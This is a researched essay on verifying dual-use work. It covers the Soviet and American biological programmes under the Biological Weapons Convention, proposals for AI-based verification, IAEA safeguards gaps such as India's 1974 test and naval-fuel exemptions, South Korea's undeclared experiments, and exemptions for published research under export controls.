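The Soviet Union helped draft the convention but expanded its own weapons programme at about the time it signed. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that was supposed to develop vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat did make some, but its most important work was for the defence ministry. The Soviet programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people and turned anthrax, smallpox and plague into weapons, according to the New York Times report *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001). The Soviet government insisted that the work was defensive.

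Biopreparat was an enormous pretext, and it worked because it was partly true. Vaccine and weapons factories need much of the same equipment and many of the same specialists. Some Biopreparat plants were meant to make ordinary products in peacetime and switch to weapons if war threatened, so a visitor who counted stocks might have found little to object to.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security service took away hospital records. American intelligence suspected an accident at a defence ministry laboratory in the city. Outside scientists argued about the cause for more than a decade, and some good ones found the meat story plausible because livestock in the region did get anthrax. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president and the local party chief at the time of the outbreak,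 told a newspaper that military work had caused it. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed the victims' families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

Western governments learned about Biopreparat mainly from people who had worked there. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a far larger programme than British analysts had imagined. Under pressure from Britain and the United States, the Soviet government let a joint team from the two countries visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Soviet officials delayed the visitors, restricted what they saw and denied that the work was offensive, but the team left convinced that it was.

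Biopreparat's deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, helped manage that deception. On a return visit to American sites in December 1991, he concluded that the United States had no weapons programme, contrary to what his superiors had told him for years. He moved to the United States in 1992, changed his name to Ken Alibek and told American officials what he knew.

Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and banned it by decree that April. In September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to open their non-military biological sites to one another, with military sites to follow. American and British teams visited several Russian civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited drug factories in the West, including some owned by Pfizer. The three governments then failed to agree on rules for military sites, and the visits stopped. Outsiders have never inspected Russia's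 main military biological laboratories, including the one at Sverdlovsk. The US State Department has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

The visits probably failed because the three governments had never agreed on what would settle a doubt. A visitor could say that a production hall seemed too large for its stated purpose, and the host could answer that Soviet planners built everything too large. Reciprocal visits made this worse, because Russian officials could make the same complaint about a Pfizer factory.

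### The American projects of 2001

On 4 September 2001, Miller and colleagues reported that the United States had been running three secret research projects that imitated the main steps a state or terrorist group would take to build a germ arsenal.

The CIA began Clear Vision in 1997. It had reports that at least one country was trying to buy small Soviet-designed bombs that released germs as a mist, and it wanted to know how well the bombs worked. Its spies failed to obtain one, so the agency had a model built and tested at Battelle, a military contractor. The model had no fuse, and the testers filled it with a harmless substitute.

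For the second project, Bacchus, a Pentagon agency assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment that anyone could buy. Officials wanted to see how easily terrorists could do the same. They also wanted to learn what traces such a plant would give off, so that they could find a real one. Bacchus too used only harmless organisms.

Jefferson was a military intelligence project to track germ threats, and its most disputed part was a plan, not yet carried out, to make a modified anthrax strain. In 1997 Russian scientists had published an account of the strain, which defeated Russia's own vaccine in hamsters. The Pentagon had just decided to vaccinate American soldiers with a different anthrax vaccine and wanted to know whether it would protect against the strain. After Russia repeatedly promised a sample and didn't deliver it, the Defense Intelligence Agency proposed to have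 Battelle make the strain.

The government argued that all of this was legal because it was defensive, and the treaty allows defensive work. At a press briefing that day, transcribed in *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (International Information Programs, 2001), Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke pointed to layers of legal review, consultation between agencies and briefings to Congress. She also said the convention permits "small, limited quantities" of an agent for protective study, but Article I contains no such words. When a reporter asked how much anthrax the Pentagon meant to make, she did not yet have an answer.

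Clear Vision was the hardest of the three to defend. The first paragraph of Article I lets a state hold germs for protection, but the second, on weapons, has no such exception. CIA lawyers concluded that the agency could build the model because its intent was defensive, and several departments agreed in a review led by a White House lawyer. The argument resumed after the tests ended in 2000. A State Department official held that a ban on developing weapons covers even part of a bomb, whatever the reason for building it. The agencies never settled the point, and the CIA closed the project that year.

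The treaty's text partly supports each side. It bans equipment "designed" for hostile use, and the model bomb had no fuse, so nobody could have used it as a weapon. But if a defensive motive makes a model bomb lawful, any government can claim that motive, as the Soviet Union had for decades.

Some of the critics didn't think the law was the main issue. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, called the secret research, as reporters described it to him, "foolish, but not illegal". He said such experiments could be justified, but governments should do them in the open, because others will assume the worst about a secret programme once it comes out. Rosenberg and Leitenberg (2001), in *Who's Afraid of a Germ Warfare Treaty?*, attacked the defensive rationale. They argued that no defence can protect a civilian population from biological weapons, which would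 leave little reason to create new germs to test defences. That seems too sweeping as a reply to Jefferson, which concerned a vaccine that soldiers were already getting.

Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, found hardly any official protest from foreign governments, even the European states that had pushed hardest for stronger enforcement. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the report.

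### The view from inside and outside

The American officials who planned to make the Russian strain considered it a vaccine test. An outsider who knew only that a military intelligence agency was secretly planning to make a form of anthrax that might defeat vaccines would have thought it was weapons work. The Russian scientists who first made the strain also said their work was peaceful. They said they wanted to see what happened when two microbes that live side by side in nature exchanged genes, but the Pentagon saw a possible weapon. When a reporter asked Clarke whether the Russian work had complied with the treaty, she spoke of American concerns about proliferation and did not say yes or no.

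No further laboratory test would have resolved this, because the strain would be the same organism in either country's freezer. The evidence of purpose is in who ordered the work, what else they were doing and what they planned to do with the results.

Outsiders also consider projects together, which insiders may not do. A model bomb, a production plant and a more potent germ are three of the things a weapons programme needs. Officials told Miller and colleagues that the United States would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done all three at once. Yet different agencies ran the projects for different reasons, the Pentagon didn't tell the White House about the Nevada plant, and nobody briefed President Clinton on the projects. The lack of coordination suggests there was no hidden weapons plan. It also means nobody in government had asked how the projects would look together,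 or whether they were still lawful as a whole.

A real weapons programme and a real defence programme differ in scale. The Soviet Union had large production plants, long-range delivery systems and plans for wartime output, while the United States in 2001 had a desert test plant and an incomplete bomb. An inspector with good access could probably have told them apart. A small programme in its early years would be much harder to judge, because a state that intends to build weapons may do nearly the same experiments as one that intends to defend against them.

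The danger of diversion became clear within weeks. In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the US army's main biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later said that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, Ivins took the anthrax from genuine defensive research, in an amount too small for a treaty inspector to notice that any was missing.

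The letters led the government to do far more of this kind of research. Federal spending on civilian biodefence was $414 million at the time of the attacks, and the administration requested about $7.6 billion for 2005 (Tucker 2004, *Biological Threat Assessment*). The additional laboratories and staff improved preparation for an attack or a natural epidemic, but also gave more people access to dangerous germs. A later article, *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, argued that projects which build or imitate threats to study them make attacks more likely, because they weaken the international norm against deliberately spreading disease. That effect is difficult to measure, but a government that has done such work secretly will find it harder to object when a rival does the same.

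Openness reduces suspicion but does not end it. The United States openly funded public health laboratories in Ukraine, yet in 2022 Russia accused both countries of developing biological weapons there. Russia called a formal consultative meeting of the convention's members, then made the only complaint ever brought to the Security Council under the convention. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The accusation was baseless, but the convention had no inspectors who could have visited the laboratories and reported that.

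### Voluntary reports

To partly make up for the lack of inspections, members agreed in 1986 to file annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, and expanded them in 1991. Governments are supposed to list their highest-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and any past weapons work. The commitment is political, with no penalty for failing to file, and no official body checks whether the reports are true. A little over half of the 189 members have filed one in recent years, up from about 70 states in the early 2010s. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* notes that the reports also vary in quality.

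Both histories show that filing a report proves little. The Soviet Union began filing in 1987, when Biopreparat was near its peak, and did not mention weapons. The United States filed every year, but as far as the public record shows, it had not declared Clear Vision, Bacchus or Jefferson before the newspaper story. Clarke explained the secrecy by saying that certain countries were "trying to do very bad things" and that the less they learned about American defences, the better.

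This argument is serious because a full account of biodefence research would tell an attacker which germs a country can't yet stop. But a report could name a project, its location and its general purpose without giving its results. If the US government had reported the Nevada plant this way, the plant would have drawn much less attention in 2001.

### The protocol that failed

From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated a protocol that would have made declarations compulsory and created an organisation to check them. The final draft would have required states to disclose where they did certain kinds of defensive research, including work with the germs most suited to weapons. Inspectors could have visited declared sites to check the declarations, and a member that suspected a violation could have asked for an investigation. The draft would probably have covered the Battelle laboratory in West Jefferson,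 Ohio, which was due to make the anthrax strain.

The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, and because the negotiators worked by consensus, the talks collapsed. American officials said that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, would expose biodefence secrets and would put companies' confidential information at risk. They also feared that it would weaken export controls. Drug companies had disliked the idea of inspections since the Russian visits of the 1990s.

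The inspections could be both too weak to find a weapons programme and intrusive enough to expose American secrets, though critics saw a tension between these claims. An honest state would declare its real laboratories and open them to inspectors, while a dishonest one could declare a vaccine institute and do its weapons work elsewhere. The protocol's defenders could answer that lying would at least become riskier. An undeclared laboratory would itself be a violation, so if one came to light, through a defector for example, nobody would need to prove what its scientists had intended.

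The secret projects seem to have played some part in the decision. Administration officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such work secret was a significant reason for the rejection. When asked about this, Clarke said "Absolutely not". But in the same answer she named the exposure of biodefence capabilities as one of the government's objections, and soon afterwards said the protocol would make biodefence very hard. Her denial may mean only that these particular projects were not the deciding factor.

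### Whether anyone can verify biology

*BWC Assurance* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues) describes how government positions hardened after 2001. Some states hold that the treaty means little without binding verification, while others hold that compliance can't be verified in biology. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that a growing number of specialists take the second view because medical research and weapons work look so alike.

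Advances in biology have made the older methods less useful. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) describes lists of dangerous pathogens and inspections of facilities as increasingly inadequate. The Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, who chairs the current talks, told delegates in August 2026 that researchers had reportedly used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

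The best evidence on the other side comes from Iraq. The Security Council sent inspectors there after the 1991 Gulf War, and for four years Iraq denied making any biological weapons. The inspectors found from import records that Iraq had bought far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents, and after a senior official defected in August, it also admitted loading them into weapons. The inspectors had caught Iraq by comparing quantity with purpose, which is the test in Article I.

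The inspectors in Iraq also had powers that no sovereign state would accept in a treaty. Iraq's programme was large, and a smaller one that bought supplies from many sellers might have escaped detection. Still, the Iraqi case shows that "unverifiable" is too strong. Inspectors have a fair chance of finding a programme big enough to arm a military, but a poor chance of finding a few people in one laboratory. Governments disagree partly because they want different things from verification. Verification will fail if it has to detect every violation, but it could still make a large violation expensive and hard to hide.

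Nobody has spent much money on checking biological defence research. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support office with a handful of staff and no inspectors. By comparison, in 2022 the chemical treaty's inspectors spent more than $32 million on verification and the International Atomic Energy Agency spent more than $166 million, according to MP-IDSA (2023), an Indian defence institute.

### The working group

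The deadlock eased slightly after 2021. That year, US National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan called for an end to "all-or-nothing mindsets" (*Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the U.S. Approach*, 2021). In 2022, members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its seven topics, listed in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), include transparency as well as compliance and verification. Like the protocol negotiators, the group can act only by consensus.

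The working group's members hoped to finish their work by the end of 2025 but did not. In February 2026 they returned to two questions that had divided them for years, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from Geneva. They disagreed about whether verification measures must be legally binding. Some delegations said only binding measures work, and others wanted a mixture of binding and voluntary ones. They also disagreed about what to verify. The United States wanted to cover only Articles I and II, which ban weapons and require states to destroy or convert old stocks. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some of them wanted to check whether rich countries share biological technology for peaceful use, as Article X promises.

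The August session started badly, but by its end delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The agreed parts include the section on confidence-building reports and nearly all of the list of what future verification talks might cover. These agreements are provisional and lapse if the whole document fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States had questions about the words "legally-binding". NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology as still deeply contested. The last session opens on 7 December 2026, with five working days to settle the rest.

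Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process could collapse without a deal. Even a deal would be a modest success. Under the draft, a review conference in 2027 would create another working group to discuss possible verification measures, so defensive laboratories will face no compulsory declarations or inspections for years, even if everything goes to plan.

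### The proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised nearly everyone, because the United States had ended the protocol talks. The Kremlin's spokesman called the idea brilliant. Fluegel doubted that AI could solve the verification problem, but he urged diplomats to use the speech as a rare political opening.

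According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on a specialist disarmament blog, the White House and the State Department published no document on the proposal, and the American delegation held a lunchtime event at the December 2025 session instead of submitting a working paper. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), which the UN disarmament office (UNODA) hosts, listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their confidence-building reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He discussed verification itself only in his last paragraph, and didn't connect it to AI.

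The United States and Germany held another side event in August 2026. The description UNODA published covers near-term uses of AI in carrying out the convention and longer-term uses that need more mature models and more data, but it does not contain the word "verification".

Software could compare a country's reports with its scientific papers, patents and purchases, and pick out a laboratory that buys more than its stated work requires, as the inspectors in Iraq did by hand. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI can help members collect and compare information but can't create a verification regime that they have not agreed to. Somebody might also tamper with the system, or learn what it looks for and avoid it.

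The larger problem is that members disclose too little. Nearly half file no report, and the rest choose what to include. Clear Vision produced no published papers for a program to scan, and the Nevada team deliberately bought ordinary commercial equipment. An AI system might have flagged some of Biopreparat's larger purchases if Soviet trade records had been open. Any analyst, human or machine, would need access to budgets, orders and staff to judge whether a defensive project is what its government says it is, and the present treaty does not require members to provide that access.

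## Nuclear safeguards: peaceful explosions and submarine fuel

Nuclear safeguards are the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes on material that could go into a bomb, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. Operators keep accounts of what they hold. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they count, weigh and sample, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. They aim to notice missing material before anyone can make a weapon from it. The agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a rough measure of what one bomb needs.

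Some people would like to copy the nuclear safeguards system for AI chips. The biological treaty has nothing like it. Nuclear material is easier to account for than microbes, partly because producing it in quantity takes large facilities. Even so, India made a nuclear explosive with help from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The standard safeguards agreement also lets a state take uranium out of the normal checks to fuel a submarine.

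### India's peaceful nuclear explosion

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had provided as aid. The United States had sold India the heavy water the reactor needed.

Both suppliers had asked for a promise of peaceful use. The Canadian agreement, summarised in *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), limited the reactor to peaceful purposes. Its wording, quoted by Abraham and Ramana, also covered "any products resulting from its use". The American contract of March 1960 restricted the heavy water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", according to a State Department telegram (1970). Neither clause mentioned explosions or defined "peaceful".

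The checks were weak too. The State Department's *Safeguards* (1960) describes a Canadian letter of February 1960 that left India's atomic energy commission to keep the records and inspect itself. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would have to write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, although Canada acknowledged in the letter that nobody could tell it apart from plutonium made with Indian fuel. An American official who read the letter told Harry Williamson, a Canadian diplomat, that he thought Canada had no safeguards at all.

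Williamson privately agreed that the terms were poor. He said the two sides had made the original deal in 1956, before safeguards received much emphasis, and that by 1960 Canada was too committed to withdraw. Canadian officials feared that if Canada did withdraw, India would finish the reactor alone, and that Canada's reputation would suffer if the reactor then failed.

India's label sounded less strange in 1974 than it does now. The United States had tested nuclear explosives for digging harbours and canals, and the Soviet Union was using them in its oil and gas industry. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 provided for other countries to share in the benefits of peaceful explosions. An Indian scientist interviewed in Frontline's *'India must become strong'* recalled attending several IAEA conferences on the subject between 1969 and 1975. According to the National Security Archive,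 a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, India had insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosives.

The American government rejected this argument well before the test. In its 1970 telegram, it said that the technology for a peaceful nuclear explosive was indistinguishable from that for a weapon, so developing one was "tantamount" to developing the other. That November, it warned India in a diplomatic note that it would not regard the use of CIRUS plutonium in any explosive as peaceful. On the day of the test, an American diplomat acknowledged that India had not accepted that interpretation (Schneider (1974), in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*). He also found that Indian officials had not lied about their plans, because they had said only that studies were under way.

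The Americans were right about the technology. The legal position is less clear. A note sent in 1970 could not change a contract signed in 1960, but after it India could no longer claim to have misunderstood. India's stated purpose was probably at least partly a pretext. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) writes that India now admits it was testing a weapon design.

The suppliers had also expected more warning. According to a 1972 State Department cable, Canadian diplomats said that India could not prepare a test without giving some sign of it. Burr explains in *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* that the test surprised Washington partly because American intelligence agencies had not been looking for one.

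Canada broke off nuclear cooperation. According to The Statesman, India replied that it had violated no agreement with Canada and had never joined the NPT. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) argued that Washington had to raise the issue of the heavy water with India, because other countries that might want a bomb were watching. But it advised waiting until India had given assurances about Tarapur, a power station that ran on American fuel.

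*CIRUS reactor's role in a U.S.-India nuclear agreement*, a later critique, accuses the US government of covering up the American role. It says Congress reacted angrily when it found out and passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The law required buyers of most American nuclear exports to accept safeguards at all their nuclear sites, so a promise about one reactor was no longer enough. Canada and India did not sign a new cooperation agreement until 2010, according to *The Indo-Canadian nuclear relationship* (2014). The Tribune's *India, Canada ink 2.6 bn uranium supply pact* reports that they have since agreed on a large uranium sale.

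### A test ban with no exemption

Governments tried two ways of dealing with peaceful explosions. In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit each explosion to 150 kilotons, the same limit they had set for weapons tests, so neither could gain by calling a large weapons test a construction project.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went further and exempted no nuclear explosions, banning "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". China had wanted an exemption for peaceful explosions but gave way late in the talks. A review conference may reconsider peaceful explosions only if every party present agrees, and any amendment allowing them would have to rule out military benefits.

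A total ban is much simpler to check, because seismic stations can detect an explosion but not its purpose, which no longer matters. Governments also gave up very little. The American programme had ended in the 1970s and the Soviet one in 1988, and few engineers still wanted to dig canals with a method that left radioactive debris. A total ban would have been harder to agree on if peaceful explosions had been as useful as vaccines. Even this ban has never formally come into force, because several countries that must ratify it, including India and the United States, have not done so.

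### Submarine fuel and paragraph 14

The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968) quotes the rule in the agency's founding statute that nobody may use its assistance "to further any military purpose". The NPT more narrowly forbids countries without nuclear weapons to make or acquire nuclear explosives, and does not ban nuclear-powered warships. Some European governments were considering such ships when diplomats negotiated the treaty.

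The agency therefore had to decide what inspectors should do about uranium in a lawful military reactor. According to the Vienna disarmament centre VCDNP (2023), the drafting committee started from a note by the IAEA's director general that provided for lifting safeguards from material in non-peaceful activities. The result was paragraph 14 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the template for safeguards agreements under the NPT. Diplomats usually call the template INFCIRC/153.

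A state that wants to use paragraph 14 must first tell the agency about the activity. It must confirm that the use does not break any promise to keep the material in peaceful use, and that nobody will make the material into an explosive while safeguards are off. The state and the agency then agree on an arrangement that sets out, as far as possible, when or in what circumstances normal safeguards will not apply. The state must keep the agency informed of the amount and composition of the material outside safeguards. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

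Paragraph 14 is an exemption rather than an exclusion from scope, because a state that removed the fuel from safeguards without telling the IAEA would break its agreement. But the agency's consent covers only matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. The agency does not approve the military activity and has no right to classified information about it. The paragraph also sets no limit on the amount of uranium or its enrichment level.

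Critics call this a loophole. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and one reactor holds enough for several bombs. The IAEA normally aims to detect the loss of fresh material of that kind within about a month, but a submarine can stay at sea longer, and navies keep the design of the fuel secret. A country could also lawfully build up a stock of naval fuel and then use it to make weapons quickly. And no one has settled whether the exemption covers only fuel inside a submarine or also the factory that makes it.

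Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, according to an IAEA estimate cited in The Business Times' *Iran will not allow enriched nuclear material to leave the country* (2026). It is unclear how much survived. Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's security chief, said in November 2026 that the country needed its enriched material to design nuclear-powered ships and submarines. He did not announce a formal request under paragraph 14, but if Iran made one, any concession that other countries win now would be a helpful precedent.

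### The negotiations with Australia, Brazil and South Korea

No country had concluded an arrangement by November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report*. Three were in talks with the IAEA.

| Country | Source of the fuel | Legal basis | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Britain and the United States, in sealed reactors | Article 14 of its safeguards agreement | Technical talks continuing |
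| Brazil | Its own enrichment and fuel plants | Article 13 of a joint agreement with Argentina | Talks continuing, after a first proposal in 2022 |
| South Korea | Imported uranium enriched to at most 20 per cent, made into fuel at home | Article 14 of its safeguards agreement | First technical consultation on 8 October |

Australia plans to acquire its submarines through AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. The three governments' joint statement *Agenda item 10* (Australian Embassy in Vienna, 2026) noted that the IAEA's director general had reported on the programme four times. In June the embassy said the talks covered how inspectors would approach the new sites and define the "material balance area", the zone for which they keep a separate account. The embassy told the agency's board that, under an agreement between the three partners, no nuclear material can go to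 Australia until an Article 14 arrangement is in place.

Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin discussions and sent its first proposal the following May, according to Brazil (2022). Its agreement provides for "special procedures" for what the IAEA (2024) calls "nuclear material under safeguards", which suggests that different checks would replace the normal ones. Because Brazil can enrich uranium, the boundary of the exemption is especially important. Inspectors would need to track material through Brazilian plants as well as aboard the submarine.

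The AUKUS governments reject the word "loophole". *Australia's naval nuclear propulsion AUKUS update to IAEA Board of Governors* (2024) says the arrangement would "not remove nuclear material from IAEA oversight". Inspectors would still verify that nobody had diverted material or misused a facility, and that Australia had no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

An arrangement could preserve much of this checking. Inspectors can record the fuel before it goes into a submarine and again after it comes out. They could check seals on the reactor when the submarine is in port without learning how the reactor works. They can also look for the facilities that a country would need to turn submarine fuel into a bomb. This reply is strongest for Australia, which has no enrichment plant and says it will not make or reprocess the fuel. Opening a sealed reactor and extracting its uranium would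 be slow and hard to hide. Brazil and South Korea plan to handle more of the fuel themselves, but their fuel would need further enrichment before it suited a typical weapon.

Suppliers can also impose conditions. A South Korean official told the JoongAng that Washington would not provide nuclear material if the talks with the IAEA went badly. That gives South Korea a reason to accept close checks, but a country that produces its own uranium would not face the same pressure.

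The governments also disagree about who should approve an arrangement. China argued in November 2026 that the IAEA's board and all its member states should decide how to monitor South Korea's fuel, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The United States replied that the agency already had the authority to negotiate. The British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) had already defended the right to negotiate in confidence, accused China of using the issue for politics, and promised that the Australian arrangement would go to the board for "appropriate action".

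China's question is fair, even though China has an obvious interest in obstructing submarines that its rivals may use against it. "Appropriate action" could mean a vote or taking note of a finished text. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, argues in InDepthNews (2025) that the Australian and Brazilian arrangements will set precedents for every later case. He adds that the AUKUS partners at first claimed the authority to set the standard themselves and gave way only after sustained criticism. Other governments have good reason to want to see how much checking remains under the first arrangement before it becomes a model.

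### South Korea's laboratory experiments

In early 2000, scientists at the state-run Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute used lasers to enrich uranium without telling the IAEA or, by the government's account, their own ministers. Every year since 2007, however, the IAEA has concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that South Korean scientists produced about 200 milligrams of uranium, enriched to 10 per cent on average and up to 77 per cent. It would have taken more than a million such batches to reach the amount the agency counts as enough for one bomb. The experiments took place within a wider project to separate other elements, such as gadolinium, which has no use as a nuclear explosive.

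Another exemption played a small part. In preparatory work between 1993 and 1996, the scientists used some depleted uranium that the IAEA had exempted from safeguards. The standard agreement allows such exemptions for limited amounts because depleted uranium is of little use for a bomb. South Korea still had to report the uranium it used in these experiments, but did not.

The IAEA asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. It could refuse because the visits were voluntary and the centre officially used no nuclear material. South Korea's Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that widens what a state must declare and where inspectors may go, came into force in February 2004. Inspectors entered the centre the next month, but South Korea would not let them take samples until it had filed its first declaration, and it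 still insisted that the laser programme had involved no nuclear material. It filed the declaration in August and admitted the enrichment.

Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck's *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (2010) documents how diplomats negotiated the model for these protocols in 1996 and 1997. Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme alongside the sites it declared, so checking declared material was not enough. The protocols are meant to let the IAEA reach a conclusion about undeclared materials and activities, according to *Impact of the application of integrated safeguards in the pressurized water reactors* (2026) by ABACC, the agency that Brazil and Argentina run to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Under a protocol, a state must declare research on enrichment and other stages of nuclear fuel production even if it involves no nuclear material. Inspectors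 can visit more places, usually at a day's notice, and take environmental samples there.

Environmental sampling, which means wiping surfaces for microscopic traces, had already exposed an older South Korean experiment. In 1997 the IAEA found two particles containing plutonium in samples from a research reactor site in Seoul. The technique was new at such sites and the agency treated the result cautiously, but later samples confirmed it. In March 2004 South Korea admitted that scientists had experimented with separating plutonium there in 1982. It had told the agency at the time that the uranium assembly they used was unirradiated waste. Inspectors could take these samples without a protocol because the site was already under safeguards.

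South Korea said its scientists had acted out of curiosity. The tiny amounts of nuclear material support that explanation, but the Arms Control Association points out that the country had run a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s and dropped it under American pressure. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* suggests that the laser work went unreported simply because the scientists' institute thought the amount was small enough to conceal. The IAEA's board called the failure to report a serious concern, but noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued (IAEA (2004)). The board did not refer the case to the Security Council (Los Angeles Times (2004)).

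The Additional Protocol also exempts states from declaring "theoretical or basic scientific research", because reporting every physics project would burden universities and overwhelm inspectors. A laboratory that uses uranium or plutonium must still account for the material, but one that develops a laser using harmless elements might call the work basic science and not declare it. The protocol binds only the states that accept it. Brazil has long declined to sign one, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

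## Export controls: published research and security work

Under export controls, a seller needs a licence before sending certain items abroad. Apart from arms, most of these items are dual-use, such as machine tools, lasers and computer chips, which people can use for both permitted and forbidden ends. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list of dual-use items. Whether an item needs a licence depends on where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for.

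The list also covers software and "technology", which here means know-how such as designs and instructions. Know-how is much harder to stop at a border than a machine because it can leave in an email or a conference talk. American law also counts it as an export when an engineer in Ohio explains a controlled process to a foreign colleague in the same room. Without an exemption, much ordinary teaching and publishing would need a licence.

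Most systems therefore exempt published information and basic research. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about forty governments agree on common lists and enforce them through national law, does this in a general note, and the European Union uses the same approach. The American policy grew out of a dispute in the early 1980s, when defence officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting university research. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that universities accounted for little of the technology lost to the Soviet Union. In 1985 President Reagan directed that fundamental research stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that agencies classify whatever they needed to keep secret.

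### Where the American exemption ends

*§ 734.7 Published*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), counts know-how and software as published once the public can get them and pass them on freely, for example from a library, an open conference or a website. An author may also send an unpublished manuscript to a foreign co-author or journal editor if they intend to publish it. A second exemption, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, covers the results of research that scientists ordinarily publish and share. Material covered by either exemption falls outside the export rules, so a laboratory that relies on them files nothing.

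Suppose a university team develops a new sensor with money from a chip maker. The company may review the draft paper to check that it doesn't accidentally reveal company secrets, or delay it briefly to file a patent. If the team lets the company veto publication, the exemption no longer applies. If the company lends the team controlled designs, those designs stay controlled even though the team's results are exempt. Because the exemption covers only know-how and software, the team still needs a licence to ship a controlled machine to a partner abroad.

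John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, received a four-year prison sentence in 2009 for sharing data from a US Air Force drone project with Chinese and Iranian students. His case fell under the separate rules on arms exports, which have a similar exemption for fundamental research.

The exemption is easiest to use as a pretext before publication. Research qualifies as soon as the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so, and the regulation sets no deadline for publication. A laboratory could share results with foreign partners for years and then decide to keep the work private. The controls would apply only from that decision, after the partners already had the results.

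European rules can be stricter about publishing. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before the journal Science could print his work on how bird flu might spread between mammals. He got the licence but went to court, arguing that his work was basic research. He lost in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether such work needs a licence.

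### The control on intrusion software

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, activists and journalists found that European companies had sold or offered surveillance tools to governments in Egypt, Libya and Bahrain. In December 2013 the Wassenaar members responded with a control on "intrusion software", roughly, software that gets past a device's defences to take data or run somebody else's instructions.

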